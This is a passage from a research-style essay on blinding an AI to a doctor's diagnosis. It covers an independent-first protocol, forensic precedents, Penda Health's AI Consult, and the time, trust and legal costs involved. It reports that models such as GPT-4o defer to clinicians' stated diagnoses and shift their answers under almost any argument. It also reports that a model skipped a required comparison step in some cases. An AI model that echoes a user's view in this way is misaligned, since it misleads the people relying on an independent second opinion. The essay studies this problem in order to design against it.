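An analyst's hunch also deserves less deference than a market price. A market pools many people's information, cancels some of their errors, and responds to news within hours or even minutes. Its accuracy over thousands of past questions is known. An AI is usually right to move most of the way toward a market price, and the Bridgewater analysis gave the price twice the weight of a strong AI system. One analyst who feels that a merger has a 70% chance of going through has none of these advantages, and the AI seldom has a record of the analyst's past forecasts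 to help it decide how much weight the 70% deserves.

The analyst's hunch may still reflect information that isn't in any market price, such as how nervous the other company's lawyers seemed at a meeting. The analyst can often tell the AI about the lawyers without mentioning the 70% estimate, as with a doctor's bedside findings.

Showing the AI a user's guess also risks double counting, since the user will probably weigh that guess again when reading the answer. The gains from showing an AI a market price are therefore a poor guide to the effect of showing it a single user's guess.

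## Procedures that record an independent opinion first

A doctor or analyst can keep a hunch from an AI by not typing it, but people who want a useful answer tend to type everything they know, so a procedure that relies on their restraint will often fail. Several procedures can make the AI's first opinion independent, and the stronger ones depend less on how the user or the model behaves.

The weakest procedure is to show the AI the human's judgment and tell the AI to ignore it, which failed in the trial by Everett and colleagues. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instruction along with doctors' real notes from that trial, it listed at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 79.4% of runs, compared with 8.3% when it had only the case. Adding a statement that the doctor is unsure helps only partly.

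A better option is for the doctor to ask the AI first and type their own view afterwards. This works in any chatbot. But the question has to be neutral, since "Could this be a clot?" reveals the doctor's suspicion, and a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations may already have a record of it. The doctor also reads the AI's answer before writing anything down, so nobody knows what the doctor would have thought alone.

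Software can make restraint unnecessary by running the AI in a separate session. The doctor writes notes as usual, and the software sends the case without the doctor's opinion to a new conversation that has no memory of other conversations and no access to the rest of the record. This keeps only the AI's opinion independent, since the doctor may open the AI's answer before settling on a view.

The strongest option is the independent-first protocol, in which software stores the doctor's opinion and the AI's, prevents anyone from changing them, and only then shows each side the other's.

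### The protocol step by step

A hospital could run it like this:

1. Software assembles a case file from the patient's history, examination findings and test results. It leaves out suspected diagnoses, plans and the reasons for them. The doctor checks that the file includes what they observed, such as how ill the patient looks.
2. The doctor, who has the full record, writes down the likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each, the next test or treatment, and the main reasons.
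3. The AI receives the case file in a new session and fills in the same form. Steps 2 and 3 can happen in either order.
4. Software stores both forms with the time and the model's version, and nobody can edit them afterwards.
5. The software shows the two forms side by side and marks any diagnosis that is on only one of them.
6. The AI receives the doctor's form, comments on the differences and may revise its own answer. The revision appears beside the first answer, under a heading such as "after reading your list", and never replaces it.
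7. The doctor keeps or changes their answer, gives a brief reason for any change, and decides what to do.
8. When the correct diagnosis becomes clear, staff add it to the record, so that the hospital can check how often each answer was right.

Only agreement between the doctor's and the AI's first answers counts as independent support. Some models, such as GPT-4o, change their answer in response to almost any argument, so the value of a revised answer depends on the model. But a revision can be useful when the doctor's reasons include a fact missing from the case file.

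A suggested variation on step 6 is to label the two lists A and B, without telling the AI which one the doctor wrote. This might reduce the extra deference that models show to clinicians. It would require another new session, because the AI would recognize its own list in the original one.

No one appears to have tested the whole sequence with doctors and a language model. The Dutch screening programme that hid technologists' warnings until a later review is the nearest equivalent, but it involved only people. Separate studies have tested parts of the sequence. Lopez and colleagues tested step 3 on models. The studies of veterinary X-rays and heart sounds tested step 2 and found no clear gain in overall accuracy when people recorded their own judgment first.

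Step 2 also has the most prominent endorsement. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, advises physicians to form an assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software. This advice protects the physician's independence but not the AI's, because a physician could follow it and then paste the assessment into the chat with the case, as the AI-second group did in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Bihorac would also ask a company selling a diagnostic tool to demonstrate the physician and the AI each recording an impression before seeing the other's, and then to show what happens when they disagree.

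### An invented case

The following example is invented. In February, a 41-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has been exhausted for four months. She has lost six kilograms, often feels sick and gets dizzy when she stands up. Her blood pressure is low, and a blood test shows slightly low sodium and slightly high potassium. The doctor notices that she looks tanned. The patient also mentions that her husband left her in October, and the doctor suspects depression.

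The doctor records the separation in a field called "impression", next to the suspected diagnosis. The software removes the whole field, so the AI doesn't receive this information until the reveal step. The AI's first answer favours Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol.

| | Doctor's first answer | AI's first answer | AI after reading the doctor's form | Doctor's final answer |
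|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 50% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Coeliac disease | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Overactive thyroid | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Addison's disease | Not listed | 45% | 40% | 50% |
| Something else | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Next step | Thyroid test, depression questionnaire | Cortisol test | Cortisol test | Cortisol test, thyroid test |

The AI is right to raise its probability of depression, because the separation is new evidence. It also notes that depression would not explain the potassium or the tan. The doctor orders a cortisol test for the next morning and gives "potassium and skin colour" as the reason for the change.

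Suppose the AI had instead raised depression to 60% and cut Addison's disease to 10%. If the screen showed only its latest answer, that answer would look like confirmation to the doctor. With both answers on the screen, the doctor could see that the AI favoured Addison's disease until it read the doctor's opinion.

### Where the doctor's suspicion still gets through

Removing the "impression" field does not hide the suspicion if other parts of the file reveal it. The software could filter those parts too, but each filter may also remove information the AI needs.

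| Source of the leak | Example | Possible filter | What the filter might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letter or test request | "Low mood, please exclude thyroid disease" | Keep the symptoms and delete suspected diagnoses | Established diagnoses, deleted by mistake |
| Tests ordered | A depression questionnaire with no result yet | Leave out tests without results, and the times of orders | How results changed over time |
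| Treatment already started | An antidepressant | Leave out drugs started for the current complaint | Side effects and interactions |
| Wording of the history | "No suicidal thoughts" | Use the patient's answers to a standard set of questions | Answers to good follow-up questions |
| Labels | The name of the clinic or note template | Delete them | Usually little |

The filter on drugs is the most dangerous, because a drug may be causing the symptoms. Leaving the antidepressant in would be safer, even though it hints at the doctor's judgment. The AI also needs test results, which reveal which tests the doctor ordered. A hospital could avoid this by giving every patient with a particular complaint the same tests, but only if those tests were worth doing anyway.

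A hospital could test how much a case file reveals about the doctor's initial suspicion by having a second model predict that suspicion from the file. The test is most informative in cases where the doctor was wrong, because the evidence alone may point to a correct suspicion. If the model names the doctor's mistaken diagnosis much more often with the full file than with only the patient's symptoms and measurements, the file is revealing what the doctor suspected.

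Forensic laboratories have the same problem with the requests they receive from the police. More than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record, according to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025). Some requests even specify the answer, as in the example "Please match these bullets to this gun" from *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026). One remedy is the *case manager* model described by the Office of Justice Programs, in which a manager who knows everything about the case gives examiners only the information they need for their analysis. In a hospital, software could do this job if somebody checked what it removed.

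### The precedent in forensic science

A fingerprint examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, which may be smudged, with a clean reference print from a suspect. Examiners who study the suspect's print first may start to see its features in the trace.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) describe a mistaken fingerprint match in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. They had compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each one alone, and the colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. An official review found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

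*Linear sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent such mistakes. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) propose that examiners analyse and document the trace before they see the suspect's sample, and record how confident they are in each judgment. An earlier version from 2008 let examiners change their analysis freely afterwards, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it.

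A laboratory could limit later changes to an examiner's first analysis in three ways. It could cap the number of changes, let examiners add to the analysis but not delete from it, or treat changes differently according to the examiner's initial confidence. Revising a tentative judgment is easy to justify, but the laboratory might require a blind review by another examiner before a confident judgment is reversed, or forbid the reversal altogether.

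A hospital couldn't forbid doctors from changing a diagnosis, since the change might save the patient. But it could adopt a rule based on the doctor's confidence. For example, a doctor who gave a diagnosis a 90% chance and dropped it after reading the AI's list might consult a colleague who had seen neither the diagnosis nor the list. The AI's revisions don't need this kind of limit if its first answer stays on the screen.

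In 2021 Dror and Kukucka expanded the procedure to cover forensic work that involves no comparison with a suspect's sample, such as autopsies. Examiners begin with the evidence itself. The order of everything else depends on how strongly it could bias them, how open it is to interpretation and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, on which information with high ratings should come late or not at all. They suggest ratings such as these:

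| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranking of candidates from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

One recommended procedure for handling database rankings closely resembles a reveal step. A second analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The main examiner judges them in random order, then sees the original ranking and must document and justify any change of mind.

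The rating of another examiner's conclusion as highly irrelevant doesn't apply to medicine. A second fingerprint examiner looks at the same prints as the first, whereas a doctor may have noticed something that was never recorded. That is a reason to show the AI the doctor's diagnosis after it has recorded its own opinion, rather than withhold it entirely.

Withholding relevant facts can also do harm. The pathologist who examined George Floyd's body declined to watch the video of his arrest before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a letter to the editor about the expanded procedure, argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point for the investigation and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist. An AI that didn't know how a patient had collapsed would be at the same disadvantage.

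### Evidence for the forensic procedures

The evidence that blinding changes examiners' conclusions is much stronger than the evidence that it makes those conclusions more accurate. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, studied real casework in which a second examiner judged how strongly the marks on bullets or cartridge cases supported a conclusion. The two examiners disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions when the second was blind to the first's opinion and 12.5% when the second knew it. Scurich and Albright point out that nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study couldn't show whether the extra disagreements exposed mistakes.

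The same study shows how a reveal step can waste an independent opinion. The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones. The higher-status examiners may have been right more often. But if status settled the disagreements, blinding the lower-status examiner was less useful than it appears from the number of disagreements. In the same way, a doctor's opinion may prevail over the software's because the doctor has more authority.

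Recording an opinion first also doesn't stop people from abandoning it. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death in single-gunshot deaths. Those who began with the autopsy findings changed their conclusions to fit information they received later. This was not necessarily bias, because an autopsy may reveal little about who fired a single shot. The order of information might matter more when the physical evidence is more informative.

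An alternative safeguard is an *evidence line-up*, in which the examiner compares the trace with several people's prints without knowing which is the suspect's. In experiments with novices, these line-ups neutralized the effect of biasing information on fingerprint judgments, according to *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020). The same idea might work when an AI assesses a doctor's diagnosis. The software could mix the diagnosis with several plausible alternatives and ask the AI for the evidence for and against each. In *MedMisBench*, false statements did little damage when every answer had a supporting statement, which gives some reason for optimism.

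Few laboratories use these procedures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, very few have successfully introduced significant measures against bias, though Costa Rica's forensic service piloted linear sequential unmasking in its documents section. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (2026), a literature review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure at a crime scene. Courts may put some pressure on laboratories to adopt these procedures. In April 2024, an Oregon court refused to let prosecutors tell the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because that examiner had known the first examiner's conclusion.

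### When the AI has to see the plan

Some AI advisers need to see the human's judgment because their task is to criticize it, as when an AI checks a prescription. In 1983 Perry Miller described ATTENDING, a program that commented on an anaesthetist's plan for an operation. The anaesthetist entered the patient's problems and the proposed plan, and the program wrote a critique of the plan's risks and the alternatives.

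In the same year, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy, to critique doctors' treatment plans. It worked out its own treatment from the patient's data, compared that with the doctor's plan and explained the important differences. It used fixed rules to choose its treatment, so the doctor's plan couldn't influence its opinion. When a language model receives the patient's notes and the doctor's diagnosis in the same prompt, the diagnosis can influence its opinion.

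AI Consult, a modern critic, does receive both. It runs in the clinics of Penda Health, a company in Nairobi, Kenya, where most clinicians are *clinical officers* with three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it developed. Penda's first system used fixed rules and covered only some common conditions. In 2024 the company added a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

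In the version that Penda introduced in January 2025, the software automatically sends everything written so far to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes one of the main fields in the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medications. The model returns a colour and, if necessary, an explanation and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow adds a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

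Penda considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to change them. A reveal step at that point would cause the same difficulty, so it should come before the clinician explains the next steps.

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Some of this difference could reflect better notes, since the raters judged the written record and the tool prompted clinicians to complete it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

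Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), most of them from outside Penda, then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool.

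One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist later confirmed the defect.

Neither study shows that letting the AI see the clinician's diagnosis was harmless, because both compared the tool with no tool. Suppose clinicians make 30 diagnostic errors in 100 visits. An AI that reads their diagnoses flags 10 of the errors, and the clinicians correct half of those, leaving 25. An AI that made its own diagnosis first might have flagged 20, leaving 20 errors if clinicians again corrected half. A study comparing the first AI with no tool would still find a 17% reduction in errors, so the tool would look successful.

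The trial's safety review could not have detected this problem either. An expert panel examined 1,000 AI responses that had triggered red warnings and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But if the AI agreed with a clinician's mistake, it would have shown green, so that response would not have been among the 1,000. To find such failures, reviewers would have to examine visits where the AI raised no concern.

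There is some reason to suspect they would find them, since GPT-4o was among the most easily misled models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues. But those experiments used much harder cases, and the model in AI Consult had instructions to look for problems. An AI with that task may defer less than one that a doctor has asked for a second opinion.

A critiquing system could work in two stages, as ONCOCIN did. The software would first send the model the history and test results, without the diagnosis and treatment fields, and store the diagnoses the model proposed. It would then send the clinician's diagnosis and plan and request a critique that took the stored list into account. Penda's software already runs as the clinician completes each field, so it could make the first request before the clinician typed a diagnosis. The first stage would add little for some tasks, such as checking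 a dose or spotting a drug interaction.

### Combining the opinions outside the model

Once both first opinions are on record, a formula can combine them. Neither side then has to judge how much weight the other deserves. One simple formula is

log-odds(combined) = a + b × log-odds(human) + c × log-odds(AI)

The hospital chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to give the most accurate results on past cases whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the doctor in the invented case had given Addison's disease a 5% chance instead of leaving it off the list, and the AI gave it 45%. With a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.7, the combined probability would be 17%, which is far below the AI's figure but easily high enough to justify a cortisol test.

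Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022). People and image-recognition programs classified the same distorted photographs independently, and a statistical model combined their answers and confidence. A person and a program together could outperform two people or two programs, even if the person and the program differed in accuracy. The largest accuracy gap at which this held depended on the correlation between their confidence scores. Including people's confidence ratings improved the results, which is a reason to ask for probabilities in step 2 of the protocol.

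The programs in that study never saw the people's answers, so the study didn't test blinding. But it suggests that if an AI copied people's answers, the correlation would rise and the combination would be less likely to outperform the better of the two.

A formula's weights apply only to the procedure that produced them. If a hospital set them using blinded answers and later let the AI see the doctor's diagnosis, the formula would count the doctor's view twice. A new version of the model might need new weights too.

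A formula for combining the opinions suits repetitive tasks with a clear outcome, such as reading scans or forecasting. It is especially useful where people combine the opinions badly, as radiologists did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. A formula is harder to apply to ordinary diagnosis. Few hospitals would see enough cases of Addison's disease to set the weights for it, and the formula would leave out the AI's argument that depression doesn't explain the potassium level.

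## What blinding costs in time, effort and usefulness

Hiding a judgment from an AI takes almost no extra computing. Software can send the case to the model while the doctor is still writing, and the answer may be ready before the doctor finishes. The extra work falls on people, who have to form their own view, read an answer made without it, and deal with more disagreements.

### Time

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians averaged 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physicians went first. That 57-second difference could be due to chance. Six of the 43 physicians in the group that went first had not followed the instructions on every case. Without those six, the group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference was statistically significant.

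The larger gap may not be the better estimate. If the six completed about as many cases as their colleagues, they averaged just under eight minutes a case, compared with twelve for the others. They may have skipped steps, or they may have been fast workers. Leaving them out makes the AI-second order look slower, and there was nobody to leave out of the AI-first group.

Neither figure measures the effect of blinding, because the AI saw the answers of nearly all the physicians who went first. Those physicians took longer because they had to answer before consulting the AI and then decide whether to revise, which kept their first answers independent of it. The order also affected how much physicians talked to the AI. A third of the AI-second physicians typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first physicians.

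Based on these figures, a doctor who consulted an AI about five patients a day would spend roughly five to eight extra minutes a day giving their own answer first.

Studies of radiology software also measure the time added by making an initial judgment unaided. Radiologists can use the software as a "second reader", switching it on after reading the scan unaided, or as a "concurrent reader", with its marks visible from the start. Software that analyses only the image is blind to the radiologist's judgment in both cases, so any difference in time comes from the unaided reading.

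Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of software that detects small growths in the lungs on CT scans. Compared with reading unaided, using the software after a first reading added 78 seconds per scan, and using it during the reading saved 11 seconds. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the range of uncertainty for use during the reading ran from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost. The two figures come from separate comparisons, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the time added by reading first.

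Direct comparisons suggest that blinding takes extra time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which concurrent use was faster than second-reader use, with only slightly worse performance. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports a similar pattern with human helpers. All four radiologists studied in a UK lung screening trial took longer to read scans independently than with a radiographer's help, but the difference ranged from 0.1 to 3.8 minutes per scan, and for one radiologist it could easily have been chance.

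Whether an independent AI saves time depends on what the hospital was doing before, and it does save time when it replaces a second independent person. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested this on photographs of the back of the eye. One human and one AI, with arbitration when they disagreed, needed substantially less human reading than two humans did, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings.

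### Effort

The six physicians who departed from the instructions did so even though a researcher had demonstrated the procedure live and stayed available to help, and participants received $100 or $199 for the hour. In a busy clinic, more people would probably skip steps.

Some of the six forgot to paste in the judgment along with the case, which accidentally blinded the AI. Others didn't start a new conversation for each patient, so the AI could still see the previous case, which might undermine blinding.

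In 10% of the AI-second cases, the AI also skipped a step its instructions required, which was to compare its own analysis with the physician's. A model prompted to carry out the reveal step will sometimes skip it, so ordinary software should run that step instead.

People may also dislike having to think before they see an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to stop people from accepting the advice too quickly, including one that required a decision before the advice appeared. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

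Everett and colleagues found no such dislike. Among physicians who had to answer first, 98% enjoyed working with the tool and 95% would use it in their daily job, compared with 96% on both questions when the AI went first. The physicians were volunteers, probably already keen on AI, and each tried only one order, so they couldn't say which they preferred. Those who answered first also got a critique of their work, which may have made the effort feel worthwhile.

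### What doctors already do

Many doctors already form their own view before they consult an AI. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* and found that they typically worked out their own ideas first, then used a chatbot to check or challenge them. Fourteen used AI as a source of ideas, and nine used it to check their own assessment. One of the nine explained that general practitioners have no senior physician at hand to ask, and admitted mostly wanting confirmation.

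For doctors like these, an independent-first protocol would add less work than the trial's timings suggest. They would only have to write down a view they already hold and leave it out of their question to the AI, though leaving it out may be harder. One trainee warned that an AI asked a suggestive question tries to give "the most suitable answer and not necessarily the right one". Nine thought AI could create a false sense of security.

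The interviews suggest that doctors often have a hypothesis when they consult an AI, but they don't measure how often doctors type it in. Researchers would have to count that in real chat logs. If most doctors already leave their hypothesis out, blinding software would have few drawbacks but also little effect.

The trainees also lacked the tools for automatic blinding. They mostly used free apps on their own devices, and seven of their practices had no built-in AI. Ten said they could use AI ethically only if they kept identifiable patient data out of it. A doctor who can't paste in the record has to type a summary, and what the doctor already suspects will probably affect what the summary includes. The researchers contacted 48 trainees, and the 17 who volunteered all used AI already, so other doctors may work differently.

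### Answers that miss the point

Blinding makes sense only when a doctor wants an opinion on the case. The German trainees also asked about doses and compared drugs. If a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia and wants to know which antibiotic is safe for a patient with failing kidneys, an AI that receives the history without the diagnosis may reply with a list of possible diagnoses. The doctor has to include the diagnosis here because it is part of the question.

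A blinded AI may also suggest conditions that the doctor has already ruled out. If the evidence against them, such as a normal scan, isn't in the case file, two of the AI's five suggestions might be useless. Reading them wastes a few seconds, but occasionally such a suggestion will be valuable because the doctor dismissed the condition too soon.

Missing observations are a more serious problem. One trainee pointed out that a family doctor knows the patient's relatives and whether the patient tends to be anxious. An AI without this knowledge may suggest investigating illnesses that the doctor has good reason to think unlikely. Four trainees worried that AI leads to excessive testing. Blinding could make this worse because the AI wouldn't know that the doctor was unconcerned. The interviews can't show whether this happens.

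A reveal step lets the AI withdraw such a suggestion, but only after the doctor has read it.

### When the patient sees the disagreement

Disagreement from an AI can make a doctor look worse to patients. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by researchers at Penn State. In it, 135 US adults had an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

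When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. The effect on uncertainty was especially strong in people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

A chatbot that recommends therapy for everyday stress is a poor stand-in for a doctor the patient has known for years. The participants also saw the disagreement directly, whereas a doctor can consult an AI privately and decide what to pass on. The researchers suggest explaining why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mostly from patients with a different background.

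The experiment also shows a problem with judging a system by patients' trust. An AI that echoes the doctor would make the doctor look more credible, even when both were wrong. A clinic that chose its software by patient satisfaction might therefore pick the less independent system.

### When the disagreement reaches a court

Recorded disagreements may also count against doctors in malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the share was 72.9% when the AI had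 found the bleed. It was 78.7% when the AI had found a lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

A radiologist who makes a mistake is in a better legal position if the AI repeats it than if the AI catches it and the radiologist overrules the AI, even though the patient suffers the same harm. This gives doctors a reason to prefer an AI that repeats their judgments.

However, the jurors judged only cases in which the radiologist had kept the wrong answer. An AI that disagrees also prevents some of those cases from arising. Suppose a radiologist has missed a bleed, and let *c* be the chance that a correct warning leads the radiologist to fix the mistake. Using the mock jurors' figures, the risk of losing is the same with and without the warning when

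0.729 × (1 − c) = 0.50

This gives c = 31%. A radiologist who acts on more than 31% of correct warnings is legally safer with an AI that gives them, assuming that injured patients are equally likely to sue either way. It is uncertain whether doctors would reach that rate. Across all cases where the AI disagreed with them, whether or not the AI was right, the clinicians in the ear study accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time, while the veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of their answers.

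The extra time that an independent-first protocol takes may bring some legal protection, because the order of work also matters to jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors considered the same brain-bleed case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's warning already showing, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before the warning and again after. The mistake and the harm were identical in both versions. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce legal liability.

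How bad it looks to overrule an AI can depend on what the AI recommended. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely on medical experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it. On a seven-point scale, US adults rated rejecting it 4.74 on average and accepting it 5.45. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the two choices got practically the same ratings. If this applies to diagnosis, a doctor risks less by dismissing a blinded AI's far-fetched suggestion than by dismissing an obvious one.

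Doctors may respond to these risks by ordering a scan whenever the AI disagrees. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine because it raises costs and makes patients anxious. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates seems to reduce the legal risk. In the Brown University account, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. A hospital could calculate such rates for its own patients from the records of an independent-first protocol. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

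### Is disagreement what the hospital is paying for?

A defender of blinding could reply that disagreements are the reason to get a second opinion, so they shouldn't count as a drawback. Blinding more than doubled disagreements in Dutch breast screening, and some of the extra ones led to the discovery of cancers.

This is a good reply when the AI is often right and the clinician is often wrong. The earlier example compared a blinded AI with one that copies the clinician half the time. The table adds routine cases, in which the clinician rarely needs help. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each disagreement takes three minutes to look into and that, when either the clinician's answer or the AI's is right, the clinician picks the right one three times in four.

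| | Hard cases | Routine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right alone | 70% | 95% |
| Blinded AI right | 80% | 90% |
| Extra disagreements due to blinding, per 100 cases | 21 | 7 |
| Extra correct final diagnoses, per 100 cases | 7.25 | 0.5 |
| Time spent per extra correct diagnosis | 9 minutes | 43 minutes |

These figures are all hypothetical, but they show how quickly the time spent per correct diagnosis can rise. Nine minutes is very little for a correct diagnosis. Forty-three minutes would still be worth spending if the missed illness were a brain bleed, but not if it were a harmless rash. The estimate also leaves out unnecessary tests, which would add most to the cost of routine cases.

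It therefore makes sense to reserve the full protocol for difficult or dangerous cases. But somebody has to identify those cases, and a doctor who is confidently wrong will think the case is routine. A hospital could reduce this problem by choosing cases by symptom, such as chest pain or sudden confusion, instead of by the doctor's confidence.

### Which costs software can remove

The basic software is easy to build. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an anonymous demonstration based on the work of Everett and colleagues, uses two separate calls so that the AI makes its list before it sees the clinician's. The clinician still has to paste in the case, but doesn't have to remember to open a new conversation.

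| Cost | What software can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the AI | Run it while the doctor writes | Almost nothing |
| Keeping the judgment out | Withhold the diagnosis field and open a new session | Hints in the rest of the record |
| Writing down a view first | Copy it from the note the doctor writes anyway | The time it takes to reach a view unaided |
| An answer to the wrong question | Ask whether the doctor wants a diagnosis or help with a plan | Almost nothing |
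| Suggestions already ruled out | Store the full list, then mark the ones the doctor has excluded | Checking that the doctor was right to exclude them |
| Missing observations | Ask for them before sending the case | Whatever the doctor can't put into words |
| More disagreements | Show the evidence behind each opinion | Resolving them, explaining them to patients and defending the decision later |

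Most of the time and effort that software can't remove goes into having doctors think independently and resolving disagreements. Keeping the AI blind is a separate measure that takes much less of both. A hospital without the time or staff for the full protocol could let doctors skip the written opinion and still withhold their suspicions from the AI. Doctors would save the time spent on an unaided answer, but the hospital would lose the record of what they thought first, which might have helped in court.
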